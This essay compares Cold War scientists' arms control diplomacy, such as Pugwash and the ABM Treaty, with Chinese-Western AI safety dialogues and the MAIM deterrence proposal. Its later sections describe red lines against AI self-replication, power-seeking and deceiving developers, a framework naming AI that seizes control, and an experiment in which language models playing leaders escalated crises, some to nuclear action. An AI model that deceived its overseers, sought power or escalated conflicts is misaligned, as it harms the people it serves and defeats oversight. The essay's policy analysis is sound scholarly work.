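Technical arguments can go wrong, as one already had after an official meeting of experts in 1958. That summer, American, British and Soviet scientists agreed in Geneva on a network of stations to detect nuclear tests. When diplomats took over in the autumn, the American delegation produced new data suggesting that the network would have to be larger. The physicist Frank von Hippel recalls in *Arms Control Physics* (1989) that the Soviet side reacted with suspicion, unable to believe that a government would change its position on something so important merely because of a scientific finding.

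Pugwash gave Soviet participants more time to absorb the argument about missile defence. The American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on it at a conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical then, but two Americans who met him again later that year, after further informal meetings, found him much more sympathetic. A smaller Soviet-American group under Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, met for ten years from 1965. These discussions had no visible effect on Soviet policy at first. In November 1964 the army paraded a new interceptor missile, Galosh, through Moscow, and it was soon building a missile defence around the city.

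Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, explained his view in London in February 1967, when British ministers asked him to consider a halt. An American diplomat's notes from the British record survive in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). Kosygin was indignant that President Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara preferred missiles to defences because missiles were cheaper. He asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". But in the same conversation he said that he did not want to develop defences because they were very costly, and that he fully understood that one side's defences stimulate the other side's offence, the argument McNamara tried to explain to him four months later.

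McNamara's chance came over lunch on 23 June, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. The American records read more like an ordinary negotiation than the usual story, in which McNamara lectures Kosygin. A caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) tells it that way and calls Kosygin "bemused". According to Benjamin Read's summary in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Kosygin asked what mankind would gain from giving up defences while the rest of the arms race went on. Kosygin said he would agree if McNamara would consider offensive and defensive weapons together, and McNamara replied that he was proposing limits on both. Two days later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin said talk of cutting military budgets was academic while the Americans were fighting in Vietnam.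 He then objected again to talks about defences alone, and Johnson again corrected him.

Kosygin may have misheard the offer as a ban on defences alone, but he had reason to fear such a ban. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States and, as he had pointed out in London, was doing more work on defence, so the ban would have taken away its only lead. A cultural explanation also fits, since Soviet military thinking had long emphasised defending the homeland, and many Soviet officials in 1967 could remember the German invasion.

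Washington was only half convinced. In *Statement by Ambassador Cleveland at Special Meeting of the Council* (March 1967), Harlan Cleveland told America's NATO allies that defences on both sides should not tempt either to strike first, because no foreseeable system could prevent unacceptable damage. He thought they probably would not raise the risk of war by miscalculation either. His government objected that both countries would spend tens of billions to reach the same stalemate. Cleveland also reported that Soviet officials and scholars had heard the Western arguments at Pugwash and elsewhere, and had understood them well enough to publish rebuttals.

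### What changed Soviet minds

According to a State Department history, Soviet leaders delayed the talks by linking them to Vietnam and the Middle East, and Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, on the eve of their formal announcement. The talks finally began in November 1969. The preamble to the treaty the two governments signed in May 1972 includes both arguments, stating that limits on missile defence would help curb the race in offensive arms and reduce the risk of nuclear war. Both governments had therefore accepted the framing, if the test is a signed and binding commitment.

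Emanuel Adler, in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), gives the credit to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who are recognised as having knowledge that policymakers need, share beliefs about causes, and want the same policy adopted. In his account, American strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control at home, and the American government chose it as the basis for negotiation. The theory spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the treaty only after that. Adler uses this account to argue against theories that explain international change by the distribution of power alone.

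Adler's evidence is strongest on the American side. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista examines the Soviet side. He argues that scientists who had been to Pugwash took the case against missile defence to the small circle around Leonid Brezhnev that decided such matters. Von Hippel names two of these scientists: Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences. Soviet leaders certainly followed the meetings. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and the leadership learned of the disagreement. That December, government officials attended a session of the bilateral study group. There is very little evidence that scientists appealed to the leaders directly, though this may only reflect how secretive the Soviet government was.

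In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), Evangelista quotes a draft memorandum from Millionshchikov's papers, dated September 1972. It lists the ABM Treaty, the test ban and the NPT among the agreements that grew out of Pugwash proposals, although Soviet and American diplomats had settled the NPT's central articles between themselves. The memorandum was a report to the academy's own leadership on what the Soviet Pugwash group had achieved, so it may overstate the group's influence. It is more useful on how the meetings worked. According to the memorandum, they were important because people who knew the problems well could unofficially inform the government bodies that dealt with them.

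Soviet scientists gave similar testimony in a 1983 letter, described in Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*. They recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s that missile defences were counterproductive and futile. They wanted American help against Ronald Reagan's new missile defence plan, so they had a reason to give the Americans generous credit. If Soviet leaders in 1972 believed that defences were futile, they gave up very little by limiting them and didn't need the crisis argument to do so.

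The rival account starts from there. Kosygin told Johnson at Glassboro that he was under great pressure to spend more on construction and development and found it hard to explain why he refused so many requests. Cleveland estimated that a full Soviet system would cost $20 billion or more, and guessed from the programme's irregular pace that it had run into technical trouble. In September 1967 the United States announced its own defence system, Sentinel, with 17 planned sites. Wu Riqiang of Renmin University, in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, writes that Moscow mainly feared an American breakthrough that would cancel out its ability to retaliate. Adler concedes much of this in a footnote, where he lists the American technological edge, the wish to make parity official and the hope of moving money to the civilian economy among the other Soviet motives.

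The dates favour the rival account. Kosygin already understood the arms-race argument in February 1967, so learning it cannot explain why his government changed course later. In the meantime, the Soviet Union caught up in offensive missiles and the United States began to build defences. The 2022 case study considers it about equally likely that the scientists' argument was crucial and that Soviet leaders would have accepted limits without believing it. It still counts the episode as a big success for Track 2 diplomacy, which seems generous given those odds. A reader writing a doctorate on arms control also worried that the case was chosen because it was known to have succeeded. The case study's author replied that the aim was to learn how much such talks can achieve at their best.

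There is some evidence that scientists could have made a difference in debates within the Soviet government. In August 1967 Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, told his American counterpart that his government had debated the issue at length. He said that a diplomat could hardly hold his own against opponents, evidently the military, who raised all kinds of technical objections. A famous physicist could answer those objections. Soviet leaders probably wanted the treaty because it served their country's interests, and scientists probably helped them win the argument with their own officers.

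### A Chinese arms control community

Chinese scientists missed most of this. The physicist Zhou Peiyuan attended the first Pugwash conference, but after 1960 China did not take part again until 1985. China's own arms control community developed over the following decade, largely through contact with Americans. In 1988 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences began regular meetings with a group of Chinese scientists, several of them from the nuclear weapons programme. Younger physicists spent time at American universities. Li Bin, for example, worked at MIT and Princeton before he went to Tsinghua. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began their own exchanges in 1994, but these ended in 1999 because of a congressional committee's charges of nuclear espionage.

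Johnston, the Harvard scholar, has argued that this small community helps explain why China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. China gave up more than the Americans or Russians, who had tested many more weapons. But it finished a last series of tests before it signed, and by then refusing would have left it nearly alone among the nuclear powers. As with the Soviet Union in 1972, it is easier to show that the experts were involved than that they changed the decision.

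Some of the vocabulary changed meaning when Chinese writers adopted it. They translate "strategic stability" literally, as *zhanlüe wending*, but often use it to cover much more than calculations about first strikes. Wu's article is a good example because he knows the American usage well. He opens with threats to "global strategic stability" that include the rivalry between India and Pakistan, North Korea's weapons and the Iranian nuclear issue, and adds that cyber, space and AI technologies have widened the range of issues involved. He uses the narrow American sense when he discusses the Soviet-American talks.

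Officials have gone further and rejected the narrow sense. In June 2016 Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin complained in a joint statement that some countries treat strategic stability as a purely military matter of nuclear weapons. They wanted the term to cover political conduct too, including restraint in the use of force and respect for other countries' interests. China's reluctance is understandable because it had a small arsenal, and the original American concept described a balance between two large ones and brought demands for numbers and transparency. Russia's position is harder to explain this way, because Russia had parity and its officials still use the narrow meaning when it suits them.

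### The AI dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023, are the nearest thing to Pugwash for AI. The best-known participants are Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Yao signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and Hinton signed those from Beijing and Venice, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

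At the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, participants called for governments to register the most capable models and for developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. The second, in Beijing the following March, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its signatories agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. They also agreed that no system should substantially help someone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its makers and regulators about whether it could do any of these things. They recalled that cooperation between scientists and governments had helped to avert catastrophe during the Cold War.

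In Venice in September 2024, the group called AI safety a "global public good" and called for agreements on how to respond to an emergency, a way for developers to show that their systems stay within the red lines, and independent research on verification. The most recent meeting on IDAIS's list took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. Hinton, Yao and others discussed misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and asked governments for red lines that outsiders can verify. On 26 July, also in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang introduced China's action plan, which focused mainly on access for developing countries.

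The Brookings Institution in Washington and a Tsinghua University centre founded by Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, have convened a quieter set of talks on AI and national security since 2019. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the former White House official R. David Edelman draws on seven years as a participant. He and his interviewer, Ryan Hass, stress the value of talking steadily through periods of rivalry and describe a shared concern about AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The group has also compiled a glossary of AI terms. Its members had discussed human control over nuclear weapons before Joe Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in November 2024. They may have influenced that statement, but as with Pugwash, the order of events does not prove that they did.

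Russian experts, who were central to Pugwash, are almost absent from the AI safety dialogues. The signatories of the IDAIS statements come mainly from China, North America and Britain, and none is from a Russian institution. Russia did not attend the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and it isn't among the countries that nominated experts to advise on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The war in Ukraine explains much of this, and so does Russia's modest place in frontier AI. A Russian strategist could fairly conclude that others are settling the vocabulary of AI safety without Russia.

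Evangelista questions whether the Soviet experience fits China. Soviet scientists had privileged access to their leaders, and their meetings with Americans drew attention because they were so rare, whereas Chinese and American researchers meet all the time. Evangelista also asks whether Chinese scientists have similar access, and whether China's leaders could follow their advice if the security establishment objected. Yao at least has standing, since Xi wrote him a public letter in June 2024, although Xi praised his teaching and did not mention red lines.

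### Safety, security and control

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, which makes agreement easier to reach but harder to interpret. A Chinese official can endorse "AI *anquan*" without choosing between preventing accidents, keeping out hackers and protecting the political order. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, English speakers saw a change of priorities, but the usual Chinese translation of the two names is the same. The Russian *bezopasnost* is equally ambiguous, but Soviet and American diplomats still wrote precise treaties. Nuclear specialists writing in Chinese use *anquan* for the safety of reactors and a second word, *anbao*, for protection against theft and sabotage. AI specialists could make a similar distinction, though some may prefer the vaguer word because it lets both governments sign.

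"Controllable" is easier to misunderstand. In policy documents, Chinese officials have long called for technology that is *anquan kekong*, "secure and controllable". In the 2010s this largely meant equipment that did not leave China dependent on foreign suppliers, and American companies protested against it as protectionism. When a Chinese official now calls for controllable AI, a Western safety researcher may take this as a promise to keep machines from escaping human control. The official may mean that, or may mean control over the supplier or over the answers a chatbot gives the public.

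In September 2024, six months after the Beijing statement, a Chinese government standards committee issued an AI Safety Governance Framework. Its list of future dangers includes AI that acquires outside resources, replicates itself, seeks power and tries to seize control from humans. The resemblance to the Beijing red lines suggests that the scientists' ideas had reached the drafters, though they could also have read them in English. Loss of control is now part of Chinese official language. Including it required little of the government, because the Communist Party has its own reasons to want every powerful technology under control, and the framework doesn't bind the government to any limit.

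Assessing the risk of losing control of AI is now a routine idea among experts. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives it a separate section in an international research agenda. Consultations before a 2026 UN session on AI governance drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first, but only governments put capacity-building first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The American representative at the session, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth.

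Governments can agree more easily that misuse by terrorists and criminals is a problem than that their own systems are flawed, since admitting a flaw might mean slowing down. The previous section showed that Beijing readily accepts such misuse as a problem, and the concerns that Edelman and Hass single out after seven years of talks are also about misuse. Accident prevention does have the advantage of accusing nobody of bad intentions, and the Bletchley declaration, which China signed, mentions unintended problems of control as well as deliberate misuse. Both framings have reached official texts, but neither has yet produced a limit on what either country builds.

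Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, of the American government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, want scientists to take on more of this work. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), they argue that diplomats are unprepared for frontier AI in military systems, partly because the models behave unpredictably. In one experiment they cite, researchers had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Fujimoto and Benz use the nuclear analogy in part because AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence. Chinese and Russian officials may not share them, as the history of "strategic stability" suggests. The paper's "prominent example" of military AI arms control is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would sabotage a rival's bid for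 dominance, though a government that expected to be the target probably wouldn't consider this arms control.

Their point about verification is more persuasive. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, whereas methods for looking inside an AI model do not yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept. The physicists who went to Udaipur could set out their case in a few lines of arithmetic, which a sceptical Soviet colleague could check. Yao and Hinton can agree that no system should deceive its makers, but they cannot yet give their governments a reliable test for such deception.

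## The ABM Treaty and the American withdrawal

On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, allowed each country two missile-defence sites of up to 100 interceptors each, one near its capital and one near a field of missile silos. In 1974 the two countries cut this to one site each. The other agreement, SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks), froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, on land and in submarines, for five years. Wu Riqiang puts the ceilings at 1,710 launchers for the United States and 2,347 for the Soviet Union.

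The Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in missiles and was adding about 200 a year, while Washington had no plans to add any. So the United States accepted limits on the defences that Moscow feared, in return for limits on Soviet missiles. Wu points out that Congress did not intend to pay for a large defence anyway, so Washington traded away something it probably would not have built. Moscow's larger number of missiles was also less of an advantage than it looked, because SALT I left out bombers, in which the United States was well ahead, and counted launchers but not the warheads on them.

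### Kissinger's inspection clause

Nixon's National Security Council had started with four possible offers, which Wu sets out. The short names in this table are only for convenience:

| Offer | Offensive missiles | Defence sites per side | Missiles with several warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve sites | Capped at the American total | 12 | Allowed |
| Capitals only | Capped at the American total | 1 | Allowed |
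| Warhead ban | Capped at the American total | 1 | Banned |
| Deep cuts | Large reductions | 1 | Allowed |

The Pentagon liked "twelve sites", which would let the United States keep its whole defence programme but require the Soviet Union to cut its missiles, so Moscow was never going to agree to it. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, preferred "capitals only", but he expected supporters of disarmament at home to complain that he hadn't tried for more. He advised Nixon to offer the warhead ban or the deep cuts first, with a demand for on-site inspection, which he knew the Soviet government would not allow. Moscow refused, as he had intended, and the two sides then negotiated from "capitals only".

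The warhead ban would have mattered a great deal. When every missile carries one warhead, an attacker has to spend at least one missile on each silo it destroys, so it gains little by going first. With ten separately aimed warheads on each missile, the sum changes:

100 silos × 2 warheads each = 200 warheads = 20 missiles

The attacker can aim two warheads at every silo and still hold back 80 of its 100 missiles. A freeze on launchers does not prevent this. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian arms control scholar and former member of parliament, recalls in *A New Era of Arms Control* (2019) that missiles with multiple warheads raised the number of nuclear warheads fivefold while the number of missiles and bombers stayed the same.

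Kissinger's clause may have changed nothing, since Wu thinks neither government wanted the ban. The United States had finished its flight tests and the Soviet Union was about to start its own. But because of the clause, nobody found out what Moscow would have accepted without inspectors. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world of multiple warheads. Wu draws no lesson from the episode, but a Chinese official who reads the account has reason to wonder, the next time an American insists on inspection, whether the American is hoping for a refusal.

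### Three American readings

American officials who believed in stability got most of what they wanted. The United States opened its one permitted site, in North Dakota, in October 1975 and closed it the following February because it could do so little. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. Neither country built a national defence while the treaty lasted, although Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme put the treaty under heavy strain in the 1980s. In this reading, the treaty spared both countries an expensive race and made later cuts in missiles possible.

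The sceptics reply that the Soviet build-up continued in a different direction. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, summed up the complaint in 1979: "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Paul Nitze, who had helped to negotiate SALT, left because he disagreed with the American approach. He complained that the planned follow-up treaty would limit the number of missiles but ignore how much each could lift. The Soviet SS-19 could carry three times as much weight as the American Minuteman III, and the SS-18 seven times as much. As Soviet accuracy improved, American officials worried about a "window of vulnerability", a period in which the Soviet Union could destroy America's land-based missiles and leave the president to choose between surrender and the mutual destruction of cities.

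In January 2025 Donald Trump adopted the sceptics' case as policy in an executive order. He ordered an "Iron Dome for America", later renamed Golden Dome, and complained that since leaving the ABM Treaty the United States had prepared only for missiles from small hostile states and for accidental launches. He wanted a shield against any attacker, including Russia and China. He also promised to guarantee America's ability to retaliate. If the plan worked, other nuclear powers would remain vulnerable to American retaliation, but the United States would no longer be vulnerable to theirs.

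Brown's line describes Soviet behaviour in the 1970s fairly well, but it leaves out what the Americans were doing. In the 1960s American intelligence could not tell whether a new Soviet network near Leningrad, which it called Tallinn, was meant to stop aircraft or missiles. According to Wu, the United States responded by developing multiple warheads and decoys, and by adding more than 100 warheads to its war plan for use against Tallinn and the Moscow defences. It later established that Tallinn was for aircraft, but by then the American military did not want to give up multiple warheads, so the United States kept them. Both countries shifted their competition to areas the agreements did not restrict.

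Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* shows how the Pentagon pursued advantage in the negotiations. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard believed that American computers and electronics would eventually produce a defence that the Soviet Union could not match, and they wanted twelve sites. In August 1969 the vice-president had to break a 50–50 tie in the Senate on the first phase. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would pay for two sites at most, so they set out to hold the Soviet Union to the same level. Washington proposed very low limits in April 1970, and Moscow accepted them in principle straight away.

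The Pentagon then changed its mind, when it looked as though Congress might pay for more sites after all. Laird and Packard asked for four American sites to one Soviet site, and the two delegations argued about it for most of a year. Laird and Packard next proposed that the United States put thousands of short-range interceptors beside its silos while the Soviet Union stayed limited to Moscow. By then, Nixon and Kissinger had decided that the Soviet side would accept only equal numbers. But the Pentagon kept its right to test and to run a small defence, and the treaty did not forbid research on new kinds of interceptor. The Pentagon also got a withdrawal clause, which the Soviet delegates had called unnecessary.

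Maurer therefore calls the American exit in some ways the "natural culmination" of the treaty's founding principles. Advocates of American advantage had treated the treaty as a way to hold the Soviet Union back until American technology and politics were ready. This explains convincingly why the withdrawal clause exists, but it is less convincing as an account of a thirty-year plan. Laird and Packard had left office by early 1973, and Bill Clinton tried to amend the treaty in the 1990s, before George W. Bush decided to leave it.

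The treaty also led to a purge of the American arms control agency. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, was furious that SALT I allowed the Soviet Union more missiles than the United States, and he got the Senate to demand equal numbers in future agreements. Nixon agreed to the purge to win Jackson's support, and by early 1974 only four of the agency's 17 senior officials were left.

### Russian readings

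Many Russian strategists remember 1972 as the year in which the United States recognised the Soviet Union as an equal. Three days after the treaty, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a declaration that based relations between the two countries on "the principle of equality". Soviet negotiators had taken equality seriously enough to reject a two-to-one ratio of defence sites, although no one has found Soviet plans for a second site. Jackson wanted equality just as badly when the numbers favoured the Soviet Union, so a Russian preoccupation with rank is probably not the explanation. Arbatov argues that deterrence does not need equal forces, but that no government will sign a document that makes its opponent's advantage legal.

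Bush announced the American withdrawal in December 2001, and it took effect six months later. The treaty allowed a party to leave if "extraordinary events" had endangered its "supreme interests". Bush's stated reason was that the treaty "hinders our government's ability" to defend against terrorists and hostile small states (quoted in Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). That describes an inconvenience more than an extraordinary event. Russian officials have since cited the withdrawal as proof that American commitments last only as long as they suit Washington.

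Vladimir Putin called the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake in 2001 but said it did not threaten Russia's security, and in May 2002 he signed a new treaty on warheads with George W. Bush. Russia's main formal response was to declare itself no longer bound by START II, which its parliament had tied to the survival of the ABM Treaty. Russia's grievance grew over the following years. When Barack Obama's government negotiated New START, Russia asked for limits on missile defence and got a sentence in the preamble about the link between offence and defence. It then issued its own statement that it might leave the treaty if American defences improved too much. In March 2018 Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and several other new weapons as Russia's response to the withdrawal, and told the Americans that nobody had listened to Russia before.

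Military interest explains only part of this. The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its own territory against long-range missiles. An American first strike that destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's 1,550 deployed warheads would leave 155, far too many for 44 interceptors. In 2002 China had about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, so it had much more to fear, yet it complained less than Russia has since. China had never been a party to the treaty, so nobody had broken a promise to it. Russia had lost a treaty that marked it as America's equal, which probably accounts for some of its anger. Russian planners also have to think about the defences the United States might have by 2040, and Golden Dome has made that worry more reasonable.

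American officials could answer that they used a clause both parties had signed and gave the required notice. Russia "suspended" New START in 2023, although that treaty has no provision for suspension. New START expired in February 2026 without either side withdrawing. It allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. Starchak (2026), in *Russia's Latest Weapons Have Left Strategic Stability on the Brink of Collapse*, expected Moscow to negotiate new limits only if it was confident of large American concessions. If Russian officials expect American promises to be short-lived, it makes sense for them to ask for more at the start.

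### A Russian argument about limits

In May 2019 the Russian Foreign Ministry hosted a discussion among officials and experts on whether arms control of the old kind still made sense. Sergei Karaganov led the session. He is a foreign policy scholar who has advised the Kremlin, and in 2023 he argued that Russia should be ready to use nuclear weapons against European countries. In the report that followed, *The New Understanding and Ways to Strengthen Multilateral Strategic Stability* (2019), he and his colleague Dmitry Suslov blame the United States for dismantling the treaties, but say the deeper cause is a change in weapons and in the number of powers that matter. They conclude that the old mechanisms for limiting arms have become ineffective "or even senseless".

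Kommersant obtained the report, and MEMRI's *Russian Media Outlet Kommersant* (2019) translates the newspaper's account. Karaganov and Suslov proposed replacing the old two-country definition of strategic stability with a "multilateral" one. Stability would mean that nuclear powers could prevent any armed clash among themselves, deliberate or accidental, because any clash might end in nuclear war. They wanted regular talks, links between armed forces, rules of conduct for cyberspace and outer space, and openness about weapons without limiting their number. If New START could not be extended, they said, Washington and Moscow could drop its ceilings and keep its inspections and data exchanges. Kommersant noted that most of this contradicted official Russian policy, which still favoured treaties, and that several participants in the session had defended the traditional approach.

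Arbatov defended it in print that October, calling the new school "nuclear revisionism" and answering its two claims in turn. The first was that two-party treaties no longer suit a world of many nuclear powers. He replied that the United States and the Soviet Union held 98 per cent of about 45,700 nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, and that the United States and Russia still held 92 per cent of 14,500 in 2019. If China did join, he argued, it could insist on parity at its own level, which would mean cutting the New START ceilings to about an eighth, or it could claim the right to build up to the American and Russian level. He was unsure which would frighten Washington more.

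Arbatov answered the claim about technology by pointing out that multiple warheads and cruise missiles had also looked revolutionary, and that negotiators eventually dealt with both. START I and its successors brought the number of strategic warheads back to about where it had been before multiple warheads arrived. He admitted that he saw no way to verify limits on cyber weapons. But he thought that talks about "predictability" that didn't cover specific weapons, numbers and inspections were academic exercises and gave cover to people who wanted no arms control at all.

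Neither side's position has fully held up. New START's limits are gone, as Karaganov and Suslov expected, but inspections have not resumed, so the openness they wanted to keep in place of the limits has gone too. Arbatov's warning about cover looks sound. His figures on China have held up less well, because he assumed that only China's plans were uncertain, and China has since built quickly. The dialogue on nuclear risks that the Chinese, Russian and American leaders promised in November 2026 has no ceilings or timetable, and it looks much more like the revisionists' programme than like Arbatov's.

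### Wu Riqiang's advice to China

Wu's article, published in November 2021 in the Chinese journal *Foreign Affairs Review*, is unusual because it treats the Soviet-American record as something China can use. Wu does not expect China to accept limits soon, but he thinks it will probably have to take part in some form of arms control in the not too distant future and should start preparing.

As a first step, he suggests that China consider publishing the approximate number of its warheads, the types of all its nuclear missiles and most of its long-range missile tests, while keeping technical details and operating procedures secret. He calls this "strategic transparency and tactical ambiguity". He thinks that China's secrecy harms its image, makes others suspicious and may even weaken deterrence. During the Cold War, secrecy left governments guessing. In 1960 American intelligence predicted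 that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles in 1961, but satellites found between 10 and 25. Soviet secrecy was so extreme that during the SALT talks a Soviet general took his American counterpart aside and asked him not to show a map of Soviet missile sites again, because the civilians in the Soviet delegation had no clearance to see it.

Wu also wants more official and unofficial talks with the Americans at every level. The two defence ministries met in Washington in 2008 to discuss nuclear strategy and had not held another such meeting when he wrote. He argues that long negotiations steadied Soviet-American relations even when they produced no treaty, and he compares arms control agreements to the magic pillar in Chinese legend that calms the sea.

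Wu next recommends that the Chinese government and armed forces work out their own plans before anyone asks for them. Soviet and American leaders usually settled the framework of an agreement first and left the details to their delegations, so a country that arrives without a framework has to negotiate within another country's. A Chinese plan would need positions on missile defence, non-nuclear weapons that can do strategic damage, and warheads in storage. It would also need counting rules. When Wu wrote, China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so it had almost no deployed warheads under the American and Russian rules. Wu suggests that Chinese specialists might learn the existing methods by observing American-Russian inspections, if the host agreed, but those inspections no longer take place.

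He would not copy them, though, and wants Chinese specialists to develop other methods of verification. Russian and American inspectors went to missile bases, which was tolerable for countries with thousands of warheads. China relies on hiding and moving a small force, so an inspector who learned where the missiles were would also know how to destroy them. This objection comes more from the size of the force than from Chinese culture, and a small Western nuclear power with missiles on trucks would share it. The objection should weaken as China builds hundreds of silos that satellites can count.

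Finally, Wu asks China to keep its nuclear tradition of a small force on low alert, meant to resist blackmail, while losing its "fear and resistance towards arms control". In his view, arms control and arms building can both serve the national interest, and a bad agreement or an excessive build-up can damage it. Beijing has followed this advice only in part. It notified Washington before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, but two months earlier it had suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

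### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Among American proposals on AI, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) borrows most directly from the ABM Treaty of 1972. It aims to deter bids for superintelligence (AI much better than people at nearly every intellectual task) by threatening to sabotage them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that any great power would act to stop a rival from gaining such a system alone. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect governments to spy on the rival's project, then sabotage it secretly, then attack it openly with cyber weapons and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They cite the ABM Treaty as a precedent for rivals agreeing to remain vulnerable to each other.

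The fear behind the proposal resembles the Soviet fear of 1969. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja list a better missile defence among the weapons that a superintelligent system might invent, and they think such a defence could end nuclear deterrence. They treat an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help, as a dangerous threshold. They want governments to discuss such thresholds, state in advance how they would escalate, allow some verification and avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals panic.

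A data centre buried under a mountain would then play the same role as a missile defence in 1972, since it would protect one side's bid from the other's response. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers make their projects very resistant to hacking and sabotage, the only remaining threat is a missile strike, and deterrence becomes dangerously unstable. But the guards, locks and network defences that prevent sabotage also keep out thieves. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to keep powerful AI away from terrorists, so they need well-protected models that a foreign government can still sabotage. The negotiators of 1972 had no comparable problem, because a country could give up interceptors without making its missiles easier to steal.

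Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A government that stops its programme loses it, they point out, and a government whose programme is sabotaged loses it too. The objection is easier to judge in symbols. Let *L* be the loss of the programme, *W* the value of winning, *q* the chance that sabotage works and *c* any further punishment:

stop = −L

race = q(−L − c) + (1 − q)W

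Racing is better whenever (1 − *q*)(*W* + *L*) is greater than *qc*. With no further punishment, *c* is zero and this is true for any *q* below 1, so even sabotage that works 90 per cent of the time deters nobody. If *W* + *L* is 100, a 90 per cent chance of sabotage deters only if *c* is more than about 11. In nuclear deterrence, *c* is the loss of one's cities. MAIM is supposed to stay well short of that, and raising *c* to make sabotage deter brings back the danger MAIM was meant to avoid.

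Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it deters nobody. A government that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, which slows its research, and it learns from a series of small attacks how strongly others object. They also say critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, because it relies on acting first rather than on retaliation. This is a fair defence of the logic, but it gives up the Cold War precedent, which was meant to remove reasons for acting first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers that feared being overtaken have sometimes started preventive wars, and treats MAIM as the best-known attempt to manage that danger.

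Mutual vulnerability also depended on each side being able to observe the other's forces. Satellite images let them count silos and large radars, so each knew roughly how the two sides compared. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments would find it much harder to watch a rival's progress in AI than the proposal assumes. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its computers are doing. One critic quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years.

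Whether rivals believe the premise matters even more. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from an American research institute, breaks the argument into three claims that readers can test separately, the first about what China would expect to happen. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* rejects the idea of a lasting monopoly and puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from a year or more. A Chinese leader who shares that view has good reason to keep building AI models and little reason to resort to bombing.

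### Replies from Beijing and Moscow

Chinese and Russian replies to MAIM are hard to find. The nearest thing to an official Chinese position is a different approach, Xi's agreement with Trump in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) welcomes the dialogue as a way for the two countries to develop and govern the technology together. An agreement to leave each other's data centres open to attack would fit badly with that language and with a decade of Chinese policy on "secure and controllable" technology.

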